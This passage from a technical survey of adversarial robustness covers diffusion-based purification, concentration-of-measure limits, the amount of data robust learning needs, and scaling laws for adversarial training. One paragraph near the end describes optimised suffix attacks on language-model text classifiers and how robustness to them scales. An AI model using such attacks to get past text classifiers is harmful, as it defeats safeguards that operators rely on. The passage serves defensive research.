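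These results are evidence against the geometric explanation, but PCA projects images onto a flat space, which only roughly approximates a curved manifold. The 25-dimensional space that Carlini and Wagner used for MNIST still contains many images that aren't digits, so an attacker can leave the manifold without leaving the space. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, instead attribute adversarial vulnerability to the slow convergence of ordinary training in low-variance directions.

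### Moving inputs back to the manifold

Adversarial purification is meant to follow the curve of the manifold. A generative model replaces each input with a similar but more natural image, and an ordinary classifier then labels that image.

Suppose a purifier always returned the closest point on the manifold. The clean image lies on the manifold, so if it is perturbed by a Euclidean distance ε, the purified image is at most ε from the perturbed one. It is therefore at most 2ε from the clean image, and any remaining errors would be on-manifold errors within that distance.

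Early purifiers such as Defense-GAN fell well short of this, and stronger attacks defeated them. Kindermans and Staats argue that the idea was sound and that the difficulty is learning the manifold accurately. Diffusion models then modeled natural images much better.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works in two stages. It first mixes the input x with Gaussian noise z:

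noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. A typical choice for CIFAR-10 is 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. With the usual schedule, α is then about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the scale of 0 to 255, five times the largest change an attacker may make to a colour value.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, each time estimating the noise still present and subtracting part of it. This moves the image towards regions where natural images are more common. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which presents a similar method, describes the process as gradually projecting an adversarial image to a natural one.

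Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but noise also erases content the classifier needs. *ADBM* (2024) found that more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robust accuracy and lowered its clean accuracy.

### Claimed and re-evaluated accuracy

DiffPure's first reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, higher than that of the adversarially trained networks of the time. However, purifiers are difficult to test because an attack has to account for many denoising steps and their randomness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) showed that the original test had used inaccurate gradients. Even with better gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 63.60%, while a version of PGD suited to random defences reduced it to 46.84%.

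*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) later added an attacker who knows in advance which random noise the purifier will use. The table gives results for DiffPure or close reimplementations at ε = 8/255.

| Evaluation | Attacker knows the noise | Robust accuracy |
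|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | No | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | No | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | No | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | No | 55.96% |
| Liu and Wei | No | 59.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei | Yes | 23.7% |

Other purifiers lost more accuracy than DiffPure. The guided method kept 75.59% accuracy under a weaker attack but only 24.06% under Lee and Kim's. Recent work has adopted the stricter tests. *NADD* (2026) warns that the original method of computing gradients can overstate robust accuracy, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its purifier with exact gradients. All the re-evaluated figures for DiffPure are well below the 74% of the best adversarially trained network, which used training images generated by diffusion models.

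An attacker usually can't know the noise in advance, since the purifier draws new noise for every input. When Liu and Wei computed perturbations for one draw of noise and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%. Unpredictable noise therefore gives some protection, although a better search might find perturbations that work for most draws. But this protection doesn't come from returning images to the manifold. The figures for known noise are a better test of the geometric explanation, because they measure how well purification itself removes perturbations.

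### How much of a perturbation purification removes

DiffPure doesn't recover the original image. Liu and Wei found that it increased the average Euclidean distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it.

Liu and Wei also kept the noise fixed and purified many slightly different versions of the same image. This shrank the radius of the group from 1.00 to 0.24, but moved the whole group away from the clean image.

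They explain the shrinkage with a Gaussian model of the data. Each denoising step of size h multiplies a deviation along a direction with variance λ by

1 − h/λ.

If h = 0.005, then after ten steps a deviation along a direction with variance 0.01 is almost gone, because it halves at each step, while about 95% of a deviation along a direction with variance 1 remains. Diffusion purification therefore removes off-manifold perturbations and largely preserves on-manifold ones, so it is a good approximation to the intervention that the geometric explanation implies.

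Purification only partly removes perturbations. At 100 noise steps, it shrank random perturbations to 23% of their length, so an attack limited to 8/255 retained roughly the strength of one limited to 1.8/255. That is enough to fool an ordinary classifier on most images. Liu and Wei used the shrinkage and the classifier's own sensitivity to predict a robust accuracy of 26–28%, close to the 23.7% they measured. At 150 steps, the perturbations shrank to 20% and robust accuracy rose to 35.3%.

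Their fitted curve reaches approximately the clean accuracy when the shrinkage is complete, but a better projection might still not solve the problem. They measured the shrinkage with random perturbations, which lie almost entirely off the manifold, so the curve is little evidence about on-manifold errors, which would survive even a perfect projection. For one version of the purifier, robust accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than predicted, as one would expect if attacks mostly use the directions that purification shrinks least.

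Liu and colleagues improved purifiers by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. This reintroduces the need to learn from perturbed data, which purification was meant to avoid.

### Separating the possible causes

The weak results on photographs could be due to a poor approximation of the manifold, to errors that remain on it, or to a mistake in the geometric explanation. An experiment on generated images could separate these causes, because the generator defines the manifold exactly. Pope and colleagues made suitable images with a generator that has only ten free inputs.

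Researchers could train an ordinary classifier on such images and attack it behind each of two purifiers. The first would project each attacked image exactly onto the manifold, by searching the generator's inputs for the closest image it can produce. The second would be a diffusion model trained on the same images. If accuracy stayed near its clean level with the exact projection but fell with the diffusion model, the likely cause would be the diffusion model's poor approximation of the manifold. If accuracy fell with both, the classifier would be making errors on the manifold, provided the projected images still belonged to their original classes.

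Even a successful projection wouldn't show that high dimension makes adversarial training hard. To test that, researchers would adversarially train networks on the same images while increasing d, for example by adding blank borders, and keeping k and the Euclidean ε fixed. They would then measure the robust generalisation gap for training sets of several sizes. The geometric explanation predicts that the gap widens as d grows and that closing it takes more data. If the gap stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong for those networks.

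## Small error rates in high dimensions

Adversarial examples could also arise without any off-manifold directions. If the data manifold itself has many dimensions, a network that is wrong on one in a million inputs from it may still have an adversarial example on the manifold close to nearly every input. Gilmer and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it on data with a codimension of 1, where only one direction leads off the manifold.

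### Why a small set can be close to everything

The explanation relies on a property of many high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is one of its d coordinates. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical height is about 1/√d. At d = 500 this is about 0.045, compared with a height of 1 at the pole.

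On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the polar cap that holds 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions, the 1% cap starts at 0.10. Most of the sphere's surface lies within about 0.045 of the equator, so a short step takes almost any point into the cap.

A network's errors need not form a cap, but any other shape would bring them closer. By an isoperimetric inequality, which bounds how little a set can grow when expanded, the cap has the greatest average distance from a random point among all sets of the same area. Gilmer and colleagues used this to derive a limit for every classifier on the sphere:

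average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √d.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. The proof approximates the heights by a normal distribution. Gilmer and colleagues confirmed the result by sampling a million points.

At d = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the allowed distance.

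### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues' dataset has one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, without adversarial examples. It made no errors on 20 million test points.

They then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step, so that it stays on its sphere and keeps its true class. Starting from points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors once training had finished.

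They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical limit, so these networks could hardly have been more robust without making fewer errors. But the network with no observed errors falls short of the limit. An error rate below one in ten million would allow an average distance of at least 0.23. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 and may have missed closer ones, so concentration alone doesn't explain why this network's errors are so close.

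A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. After a rotation of the input, its decision boundary is

Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the rotated coordinates and the αᵢ are learned coefficients. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum depends mostly on the average coefficient, and errors in individual coefficients cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis with a wrong coefficient.

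When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, most of its coefficients were wrong, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. Their text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned all 500 correctly and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out robustness on this dataset, because it applies only to classifiers that make some errors.

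### Theorems for other kinds of data

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated space. In such a space, all but a small fraction of points lie within a short distance b of any set that has at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds that fraction, more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Otherwise, at least half would be more than b from every error, and the error rate could not exceed the fraction. Applying the same property to the inputs within b of an error shows that nearly all inputs lie within 2b of one. They left open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

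Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images in a cube whose d coordinates run from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, where an even spread over the cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, the share of its images that are misclassified or lie within a Euclidean distance ε of a differently labelled point is at least

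1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For evenly spread images, this exceeds 99.9% at ε = 1, a small distance in the CIFAR-10 cube, whose opposite corners are 55 apart. But the guarantee weakens rapidly as images cluster. If the images of a class were spread evenly over half the range of each of the 3,072 coordinates, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. That is ten times the Euclidean length of the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255.

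If the images lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold with random noise, but U would still be enormous if the noise were small. The guarantee is also weak in the maximum norm. If a class takes up a tenth of the cube, a tighter version of their bound guarantees only that about 13% of that region is within 8/255 of another class.

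Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, which turns a code of k normally distributed numbers into an image. Moving the code by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class makes up more than half of the images, at least 83% of them lie within 2L of another generated image that the classifier labels differently. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as their codes, about √k, this distance is small relative to the length of a typical image when k is large and L is small.

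Fawzi and colleagues also prove that a purifier can limit the effect of off-manifold directions. If an ideal purifier first moves each input to the closest image the generator can produce, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is at least half as long as the smallest on-manifold perturbation that fools it without the purifier. They show that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many adversarial perturbations, which could explain why the same perturbation often fools several networks.

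The theorems of Shafahi and Fawzi define any change of label as an adversarial example, even if the true class changes too, so they also apply to perfect classifiers and to people. If the theorems' assumptions guaranteed frequent failures at 8/255, people would often see a different class after a perturbation of that size, which they generally don't. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional code.

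Shafahi and colleagues note that adversarial examples could be computationally hard to find even where they must exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) largely rules this out for inputs with independent coordinates, by proving that efficient attacks exist whenever the error rate isn't negligible. However, neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the theorem doesn't cover trained networks.

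### How concentrated real images are

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether their limit could hold for MNIST by looking for a set of digits that is small but far from the others. They took the direction in which digits vary most and selected the 1% farthest along it. The average Euclidean distance from a test digit to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the network could have been much more robust at the same error rate.

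The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice as many errors, 1.4%, but an estimated average distance of 5.0. So on MNIST, the position of the errors matters more than their number. A region at the extreme of a low-variance direction contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away from them. Low-variance directions are roughly those that lead off the manifold, so this result supports the geometric explanation.

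Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method of searching for a set that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded by ε. For the maximum norm, they grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then measured the share of test images that fell in the set and in its expansion. For Euclidean perturbations, they built the error set from balls.

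| Dataset and perturbation | Network's clean error | Network's error under attack | Share of images in the set | Share after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The maximum-norm rows use the networks of Mądry and colleagues, and the Euclidean row uses the network of Schott and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a classifier could in principle have about the same clean error as Mądry's network and fail on only 29% of images under attack. Concentration therefore can't explain most of that network's additional failures under attack. On MNIST in the maximum norm, it could explain almost three-quarters of the additional failures. These are upper limits on the effect of concentration, because a better search might find sets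 that grow even less.

Newer networks are closer to the estimated limit. The leading network on RobustBench has a clean error of 6.32%, which rises to 26.29% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 5.94% of CIFAR-10 images, which grew to 18.13% when expanded by the same ε. By that estimate, concentration accounts for at most about 12 of the 20 points the network loses.

Concentration appears weaker still for Euclidean perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that a region with a flat boundary grew only from 5.27% to 6.47% of the images when expanded by a distance of 0.98. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) develops this approach, using such regions to estimate the limit on robustness.

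All these estimates concern sets of images, not trained classifiers. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning a classifier with such a favourable error set might be very difficult or even infeasible. Their results show that the distribution of images doesn't make networks' current level of vulnerability unavoidable, but they don't show that training can produce a more robust network.

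### Errors in random noise

Natural images may be only weakly concentrated, but random noise around a single image is strongly concentrated. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate pushes the image across it with probability p. The distance from the image to the boundary is then

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

When noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is added to a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 5.5. But if the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is only 0.23 away. For the boundary to be 0.5 away, the network would have to misclassify only about three in ten million.

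*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that adversarial examples follow from such errors. CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images still made many errors in the noise around most test images, so a few unusual images can't explain the problem. This version of the argument applies to photographs, but almost every direction of the noise points off the manifold, so the argument loses its main difference from the geometric explanation. It also doesn't explain why training fails to remove the errors.

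### Intrinsic dimension, ambient dimension and the five shortcomings

In the original small-error account, vulnerability depends on the dimension of the manifold and the number of errors on it, whereas in the codimension argument it depends on the directions that lead off the manifold. Shafahi and colleagues separated the two explanations by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. This raises the input dimension d without adding information. Doubling an image's width this way doubles the Euclidean distance between any two images, and they proved that the best achievable robustness, measured as a Euclidean distance, doubles too.

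Ordinarily trained networks became more vulnerable as the digit images got larger. For adversarially trained networks, the perturbation needed to fool them doubled at each step from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels a side, consistent with the theorem. The ambient dimension rose from 784 to 12,544 without making adversarial training less effective, which is evidence against the codimension argument. But Shafahi and colleagues didn't vary the number of training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger digits needed more data.

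Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-pixel digits, with d = 3,136, to CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to photographs being more complex, since they vary in more ways than digits do. This explanation fits the higher estimates of k for CIFAR-10, although they didn't measure U for either dataset.

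The results of Kindermans and Staats suggest that small on-manifold errors are not the main cause. On their images of curves, confining attacks to the manifold removed about 90% of the adversarial errors. If on-manifold errors were the main cause, this should have made much less difference.

The small-error account explains the slow gains from compute best, because large reductions in error produce only small increases in the distance to the nearest error. It also explains part of the robust generalisation gap, since a network can be correct around all its training examples and still have errors close to most other points. But Schmidt and colleagues' network lost 40 points of test accuracy under attack, and concentration accounts for at most about 15 of them, according to the CIFAR-10 estimate at a similar clean error.

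Weak protection outside the threat set is harder to explain. Accuracy should fall as ε grows, but the data should determine where it drops sharply. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network instead fails just past the radius they trained it on.

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on clean images, which is evidence against this explanation. If robustness depended mainly on making fewer errors, more robust networks should be more accurate. The explanation also doesn't account for robust overfitting, unless clean errors become more common as robust accuracy falls.

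## The amount of data that robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that correctly classified every perturbed CIFAR-10 training image but misclassified about half of the perturbed test images. Such a gap usually means that the training set was too small. They proved that, in a simple model of data, robust accuracy requires many more examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning algorithm. If the same is true of photographs, adversarial training performs poorly because the datasets are too small, and adding images should improve it. Researchers have since trained on up to 6,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides, which gives good evidence of how much extra data helps.

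### One example for ordinary accuracy

The model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The clouds are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of a centre has size 1. Each coordinate of an input has independent noise with standard deviation σ, which Schmidt and colleagues let grow in proportion to d^(1/4). At d = 3,072, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the noise in a coordinate can be several times larger than its mean. A classifier can't tell much from one coordinate, but it can identify the class almost perfectly by adding them all up, because the noise partly cancels.

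One labelled example x is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier and labels a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. If x′ belongs to class +1, both w and x′ equal θ plus noise. Their dot product is therefore θ·θ = d plus a random term, typically about σ²√d in size. If σ² is sufficiently smaller than √d, the random term rarely changes the sign, and the error is at most 1%.

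### Why robust accuracy needs more

An attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε shifts every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers w·x′ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Weights learned from one example consist mostly of noise, so their absolute values add up to about 0.8σd. The attack therefore flips a typical classification once 0.8εσd exceeds d, which happens when ε exceeds about 1.25/σ. The errors in the weights cancel in ordinary classification, but they add up under attack because the attacker chooses the direction of each shift to make them lower w·x′.

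Averaging yx over n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, and the attacker's gain falls to about 0.8εσd/√n. This stays below d if

n > 0.64 ε²σ².

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed for a fixed ε grows as √d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learner can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, about the same as always giving one answer. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, subtracts it from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Given only the training data, the shifted inputs of the two classes have the same distribution. With few examples, the best estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, so the shift is within the attacker's limit.

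The same shift works against every learner, which would explain why one perturbation often fools several networks.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with d, but that number can still be small. Suppose d = 3,072, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 4.8, which gives an ordinary error of about 1% after one example. By direct calculation, the averaging learner then needs about five examples for a robust error of 1% at ε = 1/4, and about 14 at ε = 1/2. The gap also depends on the noise growing with d, because the number of examples needed would stay constant if σ did.

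### Why digits are easier

Schmidt and colleagues designed a second model to resemble MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Each class has a template of d coordinates, each either +1 or −1. Each coordinate of an input matches the template with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). As in the first model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d to be robust to perturbations of about size τ.

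A learner can avoid this problem by first replacing each coordinate with its sign. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the sign of +1 or −1, so this step undoes the attack. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too, even at values of ε for which no linear classifier is robust.

Thresholding also helps on real digits. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, the network needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, this change alone nearly matched the best defences of the time. On CIFAR-10, where colour values are spread over the whole range, thresholding made no significant difference. This result largely explains why the robust generalisation gap is so much smaller on MNIST, which the covering bound couldn't explain.

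Adversarially trained MNIST networks also learn thresholding filters without being designed to. This could explain why the network of Mądry and colleagues fails abruptly just past ε = 0.3. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks every permitted change to a black pixel but lets larger changes through.

Schmidt and colleagues measured the need for data directly by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. At nearly every test radius, the most robust network was one trained at the largest radius they tried, which fits the geometric argument that wider training balls cover more of the ε-tube.

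### Noisy estimates and uncovered volume

The Gaussian model and the covering bound both predict that robust learning needs more data and that the amount grows with d, but for different reasons. In the covering argument, the training balls leave most of the ε-tube uncovered. In the Gaussian model, the inputs fill all d dimensions, so perturbations have no low-dimensional manifold to leave. The correct form of the classifier is given, and data is needed only to estimate its weights precisely. The √d law therefore doesn't support the claim that perturbed data is harder to learn because it has more dimensions than clean data.

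For CIFAR-10, the √d in the Gaussian bound is about 55, whereas the covering bound exceeds 10²⁷ at an intrinsic dimension of 20. A learner that generalises beyond its training balls may need fewer examples than the covering bound requires, but the Gaussian bound holds for every learner.

Adversarial training on images with blank borders would also help to distinguish these two explanations. A wider border raises the covering bound, but in the Gaussian model a coordinate that is always zero gets zero weight, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it. The amount of data needed in that model depends on how many coordinates are each slightly informative and very noisy.

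General bounds on how well robust networks generalise don't establish how much data robust learning needs. Earlier bounds grew with the network's width and depth. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives one that doesn't, but for high-dimensional inputs it tightens too slowly as training data is added to give a realistic number of training images.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

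With very few examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier. In its model, one coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates contain only noise. The attacker may change the informative coordinate by less than r/2, so the true class never changes.

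If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the learner can also separate the training examples by using coincidences in the noise. Let γ be the margin that the noise coordinates alone provide. The classifier with the widest margin gives the informative coordinate a weight proportional to r/2 − ε_train and the noise a weight proportional to γ. Adversarial training moves the examples towards the true boundary, so the informative coordinate separates them less well and the classifier relies more on coincidences. With noise of standard deviation 1, its robust error is

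Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε) / γ ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, ε is the attacker's budget, and ε_train is zero for ordinary training. If d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12, γ is about 4.4. At ε = 4.5, the robust error is then about 2% after ordinary training and 30% after adversarial training at the same radius.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in images when the attack hid or obscured the object. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training against 2 × 2 black masks increased robust error on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and reduced it on large ones. For photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, training against changes in lighting hurt with fewer than about 200 images and helped with more. Early stopping didn't remove the effect. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training increased it, although stronger training attacks usually improve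 robustness.

These attacks target the information that identifies the class. Clarysse and colleagues don't show the effect for ordinary maximum-norm perturbations, and adversarial training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images clearly makes networks more robust to those. Their result is best read as an extreme case of the data shortage, in which adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by more than it improves stability.

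### Unlabelled and generated images

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary error and instability, the tendency of predictions to change under perturbation. A learner can measure instability without labels by comparing the network's predictions before and after an attack. They prove that, given enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning, and they report better robust generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues credit Carmon and colleagues (2019) with showing that unlabelled images significantly improve robust accuracy.

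Generated images help too. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a result by Gowal and colleagues of 63.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a large network and a million synthetic images. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a network of the same size and images from better diffusion models. Training details also affect robust accuracy, so the images may not account for the whole seven-point gain. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment, they got only 59.92%, despite carefully checking their code and settings.

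Gains from generated images raise a problem for the statistical account. A generator for CIFAR-10 normally learns from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier, so training a generator, sampling from it and training a classifier on the samples is one more learning algorithm applied to those images. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, including this one. If the original images contained too little information for a robust classifier, generated images couldn't make up for it. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The later gains indicate that its images contained enough information for much higher robust accuracy than the 47% their network reached, and that adversarial training on the originals alone did not make full use of it.

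New photographs, unlike generated images, add information. Comparing equal numbers of the two, with the same network and training procedure, would show how much of the benefit comes from that information.

### Scaling laws and image quality

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how slowly robust accuracy grows with compute, and also fitted a statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its training settings. The most useful predictors were whether the training set included synthetic images, the loss function and the number of parameters. Networks trained with synthetic images gained much more from additional compute. The choice of loss function mattered more for networks trained without synthetic images, while network size mattered more for those trained with them.

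Bartoldson and colleagues varied the amount and quality of the data more systematically, in 238 training runs. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images are statistically closer to real ones, and which ranged from 35.54 for their worst generator to 1.65 for their best. For a network with P parameters and n training images, they fitted the loss as

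L = A/P^α + B/n^β + E.

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Low image quality raises E and changes B, so adding more poor images cannot make up for their low quality.

| Training images | Predicted loss at 10²⁵ operations | Predicted loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, FID 1.76 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
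| Hypothetical perfect images, FID 0 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

By this fit, perfect images with 10²⁵ operations would give a lower loss than unlimited compute with images from one of the best generators. A second formula, fitted to all the runs, makes the two about equal. In both cases, the small remaining flaws in the generated images cost about as much as a finite compute budget does. (This loss combines errors on clean and perturbed images, so it isn't a direct measure of robust accuracy.)

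According to the fits, the size of the network and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, if the images are good. With the worst images, extra compute should go mostly into the network. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same training compute, reached 71.59%. Another network, trained without any real images, reached 71.7%. The record of 73.71% came from 500 million training examples drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

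However, the scaling law can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. In the runs used to fit it, each network was trained on nearly every image only once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps. Repeating a smaller dataset for the same number of steps would show how much the additional images contribute.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from the fitted loss that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited perfect images, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They conclude that progress will require better algorithms and architectures as well as scale. The estimate extends the fitted curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run used to fit it, and a small error in the exponents would change the figure greatly. A safer conclusion is that current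 methods bring small and shrinking gains.

### Perturbed images whose class has changed

Bartoldson and colleagues asked, because of the predicted ceiling, whether people could classify the images their best network got wrong. AutoAttack had fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the original versions.

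An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the participants made the same wrong choice, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

On average, the participants chose the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 perturbed images. Their overall accuracy would be 90.46% if they were right about all the images that the network classified correctly. But they also misclassified more than a tenth of the unperturbed versions, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise, so only about two-thirds of their errors seem to be due to the attack.

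Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the average human score to 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points, so invalid images explain why 100% is out of reach but not why the network does worse than people.

The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling of 90% may be partly a coincidence. The images were made with AutoAttack to fool one network, so the human score doesn't measure how people would perform under an attack aimed at them. Bartoldson and colleagues note earlier evidence that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. Attacks on a better network could therefore produce more invalid images, which would lower the human score on the same benchmark. The study was also small, and its participants were members of the team that predicted the ceiling.

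Invalid images may affect training as well. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can change an image's class. The network then learns to give the changed image its old label. More data wouldn't solve this problem, because the attacks would change the class of some of the new images too.

### Results from larger pretrained models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more optimistic result for larger networks for ordinary photographs: the average success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But that average covers random perturbations, masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of these involves a search for the worst perturbation within a small radius, so the result doesn't contradict the slow gains under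 AutoAttack.

Adversarial training of language models similarly combines more efficient use of data with heavy use of compute. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers against attacks that append a few carefully chosen words or word fragments to a message. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach the same robustness. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often, although this advantage shrank as models grew. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. To bring attack success on a spam filter below 10%, a model ten times larger needed about four times the compute and 38% as many examples. Smaller models followed a different training schedule, which may have exaggerated what they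 needed. These results look better than those on CIFAR-10, where no amount of training has come close to a 10% failure rate, but appending a short suffix is a very different attack from making small changes to every pixel. The protection was also narrow, since no model trained against random suffixes met the 10% target against optimised ones.

### How quickly data should close the gap

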